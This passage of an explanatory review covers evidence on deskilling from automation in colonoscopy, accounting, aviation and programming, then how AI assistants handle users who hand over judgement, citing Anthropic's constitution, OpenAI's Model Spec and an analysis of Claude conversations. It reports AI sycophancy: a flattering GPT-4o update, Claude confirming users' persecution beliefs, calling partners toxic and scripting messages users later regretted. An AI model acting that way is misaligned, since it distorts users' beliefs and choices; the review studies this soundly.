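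Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced one of these systems, Olympus's ENDO-AID, in late 2021. The system then came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival because the doctors were still getting used to it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years' experience.

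Before they had AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds ratio was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89), where 1 would mean no change.

A fall of this size could be serious. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that each extra point of detection rate goes with a 3 per cent lower risk of cancer, so a six-point fall would mean a risk about a fifth higher. But that estimate comes from comparing different doctors, and it may not apply if doctors still find the most dangerous growths as often. The Polish doctors found 6.2 advanced adenomas per hundred examinations before the AI and 6.3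 after. These are small numbers, and the true rate could have risen or fallen by about three per hundred.

### What else changed in Poland

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, within weeks of the AI's arrival. This left the centres with spare capacity, so they took more patients from their waiting lists. The study covers 795 examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 after, including those done with AI. If the patients from the waiting lists had fewer adenomas than earlier patients, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors looked just as carefully.

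The results on days with AI fit this explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations on those days, three percentage points below their rate before they had the system. The difference could be due to chance, but in randomised trials AI raises the rate by about eight points on average. Deskilling would also fit the results, because doctors who had started to search less carefully would probably find less on both kinds of day. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for what they knew about the patients, but they didn't know the reason for the examination in 35 per cent of cases before the AI and 40 per cent after.

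The fall was also uneven. Two centres with initial rates of 29.4 and 39.7 per cent fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points, while the two that started near 22 per cent fell by roughly one and four. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by an ordinary one. Much of the overall fall came from five doctors, all women, whose rate went from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The rate for the 14 men went from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change small enough to be chance.

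Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks the two groups of patients probably still differ after the adjustment. She also points out that the study has no record of withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back. If busier doctors spent less time on each patient after January, they would have found fewer adenomas even if their skill had not declined.

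The journal later printed several letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their work was hypothesis-generating and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that earlier randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI. In the months after AI arrived in their study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with it and 22.4 per cent without it. A trial confined to those months would show a gain of about three percentage points from AI, although the doctors had done better before they had it. Zhou considers the claim about earlier trials hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the control groups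 had been using AI.

### A trial that took the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies without AI, then 100 with the GI Genius system, then 100 after the researchers had removed it, and together they did 5,013. Six doctors were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp that looked 5 millimetres across or larger.

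They expected AI to raise detection in both groups and the gain to last after they removed the AI. The experienced doctors' detection rate barely changed. The inexperienced doctors did better with the AI but showed no reliable gain once it was removed.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counted as detection | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
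| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, unaided, after against before | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The inexperienced doctors' rate seems to have risen from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the odds ratio, which allows for differences between doctors, is close to 1. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase, which pushed up the average. Of the 13 doctors, six found less after the AI than before it, five found more and two stayed about the same.

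The Norwegian odds ratios after the AI's removal don't adjust for differences between patients. In the last phase, the inexperienced group's patients were older (a median of 61 against 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, in which doctors find polyps less often. More were having a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer, and doctors find polyps in most such patients. All three changes make finding polyps more likely, so the group's adjusted ratio would probably be lower than 1.03.

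The inexperienced doctors were also still learning, and would ordinarily have improved by their last phase, which came on average about two years after they started the trial. No comparison group trained without AI, so the trial can't show whether the added experience hid a loss of skill. The experienced doctors are a better test of deskilling. Their mix of patients changed less, and the main change, a smaller share of check-ups after earlier polyps, would have lowered their rate slightly.

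Some later accounts do not assess the Norwegian trial. Sánchez, writing in October 2026, appraised nine central studies, including the Polish study but not the Norwegian trial, and concluded that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. Lenharo, writing two weeks after the trial appeared, did not mention it and presented the Polish study as showing how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities.

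### Lost skill or lapsed attention

The Polish and Norwegian results disagree less than they seem to. For experienced doctors, dividing the Polish odds ratio by the Norwegian one gives 0.74, with a rough 95 per cent interval from 0.54 to 1.03, so chance could just about explain the difference. The Norwegian result is compatible with a fall from 28 to 23 per cent, and the Polish result with a fall of less than two percentage points.

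The studies also counted different things. In randomised trials the extra growths that doctors find with AI tend to be small, and Spadaccini and colleagues describe a study in which most were under 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors had mainly stopped noticing tiny adenomas, the Norwegian measure would have missed the same change. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation. But the Norwegian measure included serrated lesions, which are often flat and easy to overlook, and the Polish one left most of them out. In a letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried that AI might particularly harm detection of these lesions, and Budzyń and colleagues agreed that deskilling could be worse for them.

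Pedersen and colleagues point mainly to timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while they still had it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether. The decline may therefore disappear after AI is withdrawn completely.

This would make sense if the Polish doctors had kept their skill but stopped using it fully. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that people who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which physicians reading mammograms found less when they expected AI support. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years, especially as the doctors did nearly half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues rule out an unrelated drift in skill because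 experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in so short a period, and much the same reasoning counts against rapid skill loss from AI.

A missed adenoma is equally bad for the patient whether the doctor was inattentive or had lost skill, but the remedies differ. Inattentive doctors might recover if they were told their detection rates, while doctors who have lost skill need practice. To tell the two causes apart, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then remove it from everyone and track their detection rates weekly. A quick recovery would suggest inattention, and a slow one would suggest lost skill. Neither study reports results in this way.

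A third study, by Okumura and colleagues in Japan, found that detection without AI did not decline after the system came into use. Its main weakness, according to Pedersen and colleagues, is that it ran for three years, long enough for ordinary learning to mask a loss of skill. An editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, nevertheless calls the result a reassuring signal.

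### Accountants whose software disappeared

The Polish doctors may have got worse while they still had AI on other days. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who lost their depreciation software altogether. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI in the current sense, but it took over the same kind of judgement.

In the firm's country, the depreciation figure in a company's accounts can legitimately differ from the one in its tax return. If nobody reconciles the two, the differences build up over the years and become hard to trace. Official guidance gives little practical help, and accountants learn to reconcile the figures mainly by doing it. A director at the national association of accounting firms told the researchers that every accountant should be able to do this work.

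The researchers were interviewing staff about automation in general when three experienced accountants mentioned that they had been struggling with the work since the firm stopped using the software. One, who had been at the firm for 15 years, described feeling unsure how to do the task. The researchers returned several times and conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, including two managers at the software company. They avoided the term "skill erosion" unless the interviewee used it first. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) had already reported on the same firm and how its staff recovered.

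In one respect this is stronger evidence of lost skill than either colonoscopy study, because the accountants could not do the task properly even when they tried. It is weaker in that nobody tested them before the software arrived, so any estimate of how much they lost relies on their memories. Some of their difficulty may also have come from the extra manual work that the new, less automated system required. A firm where nobody had trouble after such a change would be unlikely to attract a case study, so this case does not show how common the problem is.

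### What pilots keep and what they forget

In their reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues pointed to aviation, where automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. An earlier experiment suggests that pilots retain aircraft handling better than other flying skills. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flying hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which calculates the route and follows it from point to point.

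Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and its guidance display switched off. The group still mostly held its assigned course, height and speed when flying that way in the simulator. Casner and colleagues call the pilots' handling skills somewhat rusty but largely intact.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with manual flight. All had trained to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Without the computer, only one completed the exercise with no significant error. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to break off the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe height. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, but the pilots failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

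The researchers also disabled the cockpit's warning system and made instruments fail. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. Five never compared it with the other altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than those who didn't, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

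Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues infer that pilots keep these skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they let it run without paying attention. With 16 pilots the correlations are imprecise, and a pilot whose mind wanders easily might make more errors in any cockpit. The experiment also has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison with pilots who fly without a computer, so some of the errors may be unrelated to automation.

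The results agree with an older experiment that did measure forgetting. In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated. If the same holds in medicine, an endoscopist who relies on AI might search the bowel less systematically, and detection rates would fall even though the camera work still looked smooth.

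### Practice records of competitive programmers

The doctors, accountants and pilots had their skills before automation, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* studies people who were still building theirs. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on puzzles and enter contests, from 2018 to 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so the paper infers it from a pattern in which a user solves more problems at the first attempt, makes fewer attempts per solved problem and does rapid debugging less often.

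Among ordinary users, those who showed this pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved more slowly. A difference of one standard deviation went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, which is about 6 per cent of the average gain. The link was weaker and not statistically significant among users on the rosters of two elite competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. In one of these, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the link reversed. Contestants who had started in the AI era and shifted more towards the pattern had higher team scores, though this result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

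The paper's explanation is that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that only the second group get through qualifying rounds without AI. But programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve, so among finalists the pattern may simply reflect improvement. The Codeforces ratings are also a doubtful measure of skill, because they rank users against one another in unsupervised contests, where someone who works honestly can lose ground to rivals who use AI. The records show that the same style of practice can go with different results, but they don't show that AI slowed anyone's progress.

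The paper also cites two cases in which machines left people better off. Training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to think. In a call centre, staff who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they started using it. Both cases are evidence against treating skill loss as the normal result of working with a machine.

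### Skills that can be let go

Even where a skill fades, the loss may not matter much. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they don't need that skill, because they can deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

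Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, whose study of accountants documents one of the clearest cases of harm, accept that some old skills can be given up. Typing has replaced much handwriting and automatic gearboxes have replaced manual ones, and a profession that insisted on keeping every old skill would have less time to learn new ones. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar case for colonoscopy, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor with a reliable system might spend less effort watching each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and judging which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities doctors need if the system is absent, faulty or misleading. The Polish study found no sign of such a benefit, since doctors detected no more with AI than before, but it didn't measure how well they judged what they found.

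People can safely let a skill go if the machine is accurate and available when they need it, and if nobody needs the skill to check its work. The accountants' firm gave up working software to simplify its computer systems. Its accountants could have done without their depreciation skills only if the firm had never changed its software, and even then they would have been answerable to clients for figures they no longer understood.

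Checking is the harder part of the condition. An automatic gearbox needs no expert supervision because a driver notices at once when it fails, but a missed adenoma can go unnoticed until a cancer appears years later. According to Spadaccini and colleagues, AI still has trouble with flat and serrated lesions, and it can only mark what the doctor has brought into view. Doctors therefore still need to search for themselves. Cockpit computers are far more dependable, but when two altimeters disagree, someone has to work out which one is right, and this was one of the tasks that the pilots in Casner's study did badly.

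Even in surgery the condition seems to hold only in part. Surgeons can handle many of the old complications without opening the abdomen, but presumably not all, so some still need to know how to operate that way. A profession can rely on a few members to keep such a skill, as long as they get enough cases to stay good at it and can teach it to others. *When the Scaffold Stays On* recounts earlier research which found that robotic surgery let the expert at the console operate with less help, and trainees lost much of the participation through which they used to learn. Letting a skill go is riskier when it happens by default, because a hospital may find out that it needed the skill only after the last people who had it have retired. The accountants began to recover their skill, but they were relearning work they had once known how to do.

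## How AI assistants behave when users hand over their judgement

The polyp detectors in the colonoscopy studies marked the image regardless of what the doctor hoped to see, but a chatbot can respond in different ways. If the analyst asks whether to hold the fund, it can give her a verdict, ask what she thinks, or praise a view she has already hinted at. Its response depends largely on how the developer trained it, and two of the leading developers have published how they want their models to behave.

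### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the document as a crucial part of training that directly shapes how Claude behaves. The full text, *Claude's Constitution*, treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply supply it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is against their interest.

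Anthropic also wants Claude to foster independent thinking, avoid flattery and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because Claude, unlike a human adviser, talks with so many people at once that nudging them all towards its opinions could affect society as a whole. But the company accepts that people may rely on an AI without checking, as they rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided their trust responds to how reliable the source is. Philosophers who defend deference set much the same condition. Anthropic also objects to lectures, needless warnings and condescension about people's ability to make their own decisions. If Claude holds back part of an answer, it should say so rather than pass off a weaker answer as its best.

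*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, this means that models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI says that a model fails its users if it aims at immediate approval, but replaces their judgement with its own if it privately decides what they "really" want. The model may therefore point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's own decision.

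If the analyst types only "hold or sell?" at half past three, she should get an answer under either document. Claude should also express no more confidence than the evidence supports and volunteer what she would probably want to know, such as the date of the fee figures. OpenAI likewise wants its models to be open about what they do and do not know. The documents differ more on what the assistant may do with inferences about her. Anthropic lets Claude act on a reasonable inference that her dependence is bad for her, while OpenAI has the model raise such a guess with her and let her decide. The difference may matter little in practice, because the assistant cannot know that she is new to the job unless she or her employer mentions it, and the same question could come from her manager, who would lose nothing by getting a short answer.

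Her employer could settle the matter in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in May 2024, gives the example of a developer who sets up a maths tutor for a 14-year-old algebra student and tells the model to offer hints but never the full solution. If the student asks for the solution anyway, the model should follow the developer's instruction. Anthropic also lets companies that build on Claude restrict what it does for their users. The Turkish tutor that avoided the harm done by the plain chatbot worked on the same principle. OpenAI and Anthropic both let someone else impose a structure on the delegation, but a person who opens the ordinary chatbot gets one only if she asks.

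### How far the models follow the rules

OpenAI greatly expanded the Model Spec in February 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that the company wanted ChatGPT to act as a firm sounding board and not to hand out praise. In April, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. *SpecEval* (2025) uses this episode to illustrate the gap between what developers promise in such documents and what their models do. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version of the Model Spec.

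*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) directly tests six behaviours of AI assistants, including encouraging learning, leaving important decisions to the user and avoiding manipulation of the user's values. Language models simulate users' questions, check that the questions are suitable and grade the assistant's replies.

The assistants gave low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between developers and between behaviours. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation, so an overall ranking depends on how much weight each behaviour gets. Someone asking whether to leave her husband, for example, has more reason to care about value manipulation than a student who wants help with algebra. Support did not consistently increase with a model's capability or its training in following instructions, so developers can't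 expect the problem to disappear as their models improve.

The test had no human users, so it can't show whether people with a high-scoring assistant think more independently. It also came out before the current constitution and Model Spec, so it can't show whether their new wording has had any effect.

### Agreement that carries no information

People adopted the machine's mistakes in the experiments with planted errors, but a flattering assistant repeats people's own mistakes back to them, which can look like independent confirmation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared people who got advice about conflicts with others from a flattering model with people who got it from a non-flattering one. Those with the flattering model were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. They also rated its responses as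 better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

The flattering model mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to bring up that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model narrowed people's attention to their own side, though they present this analysis as exploratory. They conclude that anyone can be susceptible, including people who are neither vulnerable nor naive about technology. Because the researchers chose which kind of model people talked to, the study is better evidence of cause than chat records are. However, it measured intentions, and someone who expects to return to an adviser is not necessarily dependent on one, so the word "dependence" in the title overstates that result.

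The person in the earlier example is right 70 per cent of the time alone, and 93 per cent of the time when an independent machine agrees with her. If the machine instead echoes her view on half the questions, chosen at random, they will agree more often, but the answers they agree on will be right only 79 per cent of the time. If it always echoes her, that figure falls to 70 per cent and she learns nothing by asking. She can't tell from a single reply which kind of machine she has, because an echo looks the same as an independent "yes".

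An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could take the user's side without being asked. OpenAI's new Model Spec gives the example of a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat and now asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give both sides' arguments. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. The rule will matter more if Marchal and colleagues are right that future assistants will anticipate needs people have not yet expressed.

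### Claude conversations from one week

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 to examine how often people hand over their judgement in ordinary use. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product, and it published unflattering results. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used language models to read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest.

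They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or press her into ranking economic needs above nature when she otherwise wouldn't. She might also understand the facts and keep her own values but, short of time, submit a public comment drafted by the assistant that misstates her position.

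On this definition, neither deference nor the loss of a skill is disempowering by itself. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because he has GPS is disempowered only if he needed the skill to see his situation accurately or act on his values.

A single transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, rating it none, mild, moderate or severe. They compare this potential to a patient's position with a doctor, who controls both the treatment and the patient's understanding of it. That control creates the potential for harm, whether or not the doctor abuses it.

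| Potential for | Moderate | Severe | Share severe | Share moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or makes information up | 0.076% | about 0.5% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 0.01% to 0.076% | about 0.5% |
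| Distorted actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | about 0.9% |

The last column is the number of conversations the researchers grouped under each heading, divided by 1.5 million. Severe cases were rare, but roughly one conversation in 115 showed at least moderate delegation of decisions that involve the user's values. Rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

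The study measures something closer to the surrender of personal judgement than to automation bias, so its low rates do not mean that unstructured delegation is rare. A programmer who pastes in code she doesn't understand, or an accountant who accepts a wrong depreciation figure, would hardly register on its scale, because neither decision involves personal values.

When Claude did distort beliefs, it most often flattered users by agreeing that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. The next most common fault was false precision about things nobody could know, usually what another person was thinking. It seldom invented facts. In most of these conversations, the distortion grew as the user built on each confirmation. In the cases about values, Claude judged users' partners, calling them toxic or narcissistic, and users nearly always asked for these judgements. In the cases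 about actions, it most often wrote complete scripts, such as messages to a romantic interest with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users did not object often in these cases, but they objected more often than in the cases about values.

The researchers also looked for people who openly treated Claude as an authority, and grouped 539 such conversations, or about one in 2,800. Most of these users cast Claude as an expert or mentor, and some called it "Master". The classifier also picked up a fair number of conversations in which the user played the master and Claude the servant. Explicit submission is very rare, but it is a poor guide to how often users defer to Claude's judgement, because most people who take a source's word never say so.

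### How much to trust the ratings

Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. This is a loose standard, because on a four-level scale a classifier that called every conversation "mild" would meet it except where the human had chosen "severe". Small errors can also distort the figures for rare categories. If the system wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent labelled severe. The system also missed some cases, because the first screening dropped about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone through. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

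The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show how many people are affected. If severe distortions of belief were spread evenly across users, a person with 500 conversations a year would have nearly a one-in-three chance of at least one that year. More probably, they happen repeatedly to a small group. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 severe distortions a day. This assumes that other companies' models and users resemble Anthropic's, which the researchers doubt.

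### Rising rates and high ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and a new model alone would be expected to cause a sudden jump. People also talked more about high-risk subjects over time, but this can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

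The share of worrying conversations may instead have risen because the mix of people who leave ratings changed. Suppose that, of every hundred rated conversations, five are worrying and forty are complaints about plain failures. If better models halve the complaints, the worrying share rises from 5 to 6.25 per cent without any change in how users behave. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

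Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, even where users had clearly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their values. That is unsurprising, because the researchers detected many of those cases from the user's expressions of regret. People seem to dislike the harm once they notice it, but a false belief feels true to the person who holds it.

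These ratings matter because developers use human preferences in training. They typically train a preference model to predict which of several responses people would like best, then train the assistant to score well on it. The researchers tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would push Claude towards taking over people's judgement. They wrote 360 prompts that invited this, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce up to 32 responses to each, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. If the preference model rewarded the behaviour, selecting from more responses would have made it more common. The rate barely moved in either direction. So the preference model was less of a problem than the ratings suggest, but it didn't discourage the behaviour either.

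### What happened after the conversation

Although chat records usually end before the user acts, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent a message that Claude wrote and later complained to it that "it wasn't me". The researchers regard the figures as a lower bound, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot that drafted it.

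These figures are a lower bound on how often things went wrong, but not on how often Claude was the cause. A man who already believes his neighbours are watching him might have kept that belief without Claude, or found people on an internet forum to confirm it. A woman who sends a stiff, scripted message to her ex-partner might have written something worse on her own. The records contain no comparison group, so they can't show what either person would have believed or done without Claude.

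Sharma and colleagues cite several experiments that can supply the comparison. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that people who wrote with an opinionated language model expressed opinions closer to the model's. Two randomised trials of sustained use, one led by Kirk and one by Luettgau, found no discernible long-term benefit to people's well-being. These trials are some evidence against the claim that people who rely on a chatbot for personal advice are better off overall, although they don't show that those people are worse off.

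### When holding back is paternalism

To test the preference model, the researchers had to define what counts as taking over someone's judgement. If a user asked for a moral verdict, a direct answer counted against the assistant, while refusing, asking for consent or turning the question back to the user's own values did not. But a woman who asks a friend whether she behaved badly at a wedding usually wants the friend's opinion, and she may find it evasive or even insulting if the friend only asks what her values are. Sharma and colleagues also noticed that the grader sometimes judged identical advice differently when the reply added something like "but you know best". A developer could therefore improve the score with a stock phrase that changes nothing for the user.

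The same objection applies to rewarding assistants that encourage learning, which helps people who want to learn but imposes on those who don't. Anthropic gives the example of someone who just wants the code. If a user insists on fixing a bug in a way Claude thinks is mistaken, Anthropic wants Claude to voice its concern and then do it the user's way. The researchers accept an exception in the opposite direction, putting immediate safety ahead of empowerment when someone is in acute crisis.

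OpenAI tries to avoid paternalism by holding people to their own earlier instructions, but only loosely. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. When he later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check with him once, and place the order if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask at all. Mowshowitz would go further and let people set rules that take considerable effort to override. This might suit a student who wants only hints until the exam is over and knows he will beg for the answer the night before. He would have chosen the restriction himself, so the charge of paternalism would be weak.

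It is harder to decide how to help someone who has not chosen what kind of help they want. Anthropic's test is what the person would endorse on reflection, but people are bad at judging how relying on AI harms them. The Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot did not notice the harm, so they would presumably have endorsed the use that lowered their exam scores. An assistant that overrode them would have been right about their learning, but it could easily be wrong about another user who asked a similar question. A less intrusive approach would be to tell people once what they tend to lose by relying on the answers and ask which kind of help they want, though the analyst with half an hour left would probably still ask for the verdict.

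## Surveys and incident reports

Researchers can also learn what delegation does at work by asking people how they use AI, or by studying public cases where relying on a machine went wrong.

### Confidence and reported effort

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that all of them used such tools at least once a week. Participants with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more, and described checking the AI's answers, improving them and fitting them into their work.

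According to *Who Thinks First?* (2026), participants also reported spending less effort on gathering information, solving problems and carrying out tasks, and more on verifying, adapting and overseeing what the AI produced. Bainbridge described a similar change in chemical plants, where operators became monitors.

The survey measured how much effort people said they made, not how well they can think, though it is often taken as evidence that AI weakens thinking. An experienced editor shortens a paragraph with less effort than a trainee and does it better. Someone can work hard at checking an answer and still miss the mistake. Only tests of unaided performance could show a loss of skill.

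It is also unclear why confidence in the AI and low effort go together. Trust may lead people to check less, or people may trust the AI most on the tasks it does well, where they would be right to check less. People who pride themselves on their judgement may report both more confidence in themselves and more critical thinking, whatever they actually do. Lee and colleagues accounted for differences between tasks and between users, but a survey that asks everyone only once can't show whether the confidence or the low effort came first. People also can't be relied on to notice the effect in themselves, and the Turkish pupils who used the plain chatbot did not.

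### Clinicians who worry about deskilling

Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) found that 77 per cent of American physicians and 70 per cent of nurses were worried about deskilling, and several news reports carried the finding in June 2026. The publisher sells UpToDate, a clinical reference work, so it stands to gain if clinicians distrust general-purpose chatbots. The market research firm Ipsos surveyed 355 clinicians and 254 patients in mid-March, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (2026).

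| | Doctors | Nurses | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about deskilling, 2026 | 77% | 70% | 68% |
| Use AI at work several times a day, 2025 | 10% | 16% | |
| Use AI at work several times a day, 2026 | 38% | 32% | |
| Never use AI at work, 2025 | 43% | 34% | |
| Never use AI at work, 2026 | 9% | 18% | |

Lenharo describes the clinicians as worried about losing their own skills, but the question in the published report, "How concerned are you about deskilling?", does not specify whose skills. A senior surgeon could say she is concerned while thinking only of her trainees. Patients must have been thinking of the people who treat them, since they have no clinical skills of their own to lose.

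The difference between doctors and nurses may also be due to chance. If half the clinicians were doctors and half were nurses, the margin of error on the seven-point gap would be about nine points.

Worry seems to do little to slow adoption. The share of doctors who used AI several times a day almost quadrupled in a year. Among patients, 48 per cent were comfortable with an AI making a diagnosis and recommending treatment entirely by itself, so at least 16 per cent must have been both comfortable with that and concerned about deskilling. These views need not conflict, since a patient may want the fastest answer today and still hope that doctors will be able to manage without AI in ten years.

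### Doctors who say that they decide

Between March and June 2026, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in south-west Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026). The interviews lasted 38 minutes on average. All of the doctors used AI, eight of them daily. They used it mostly to think of possible diagnoses in unclear cases, usually through ChatGPT or the AI built into Amboss, a medical reference service.

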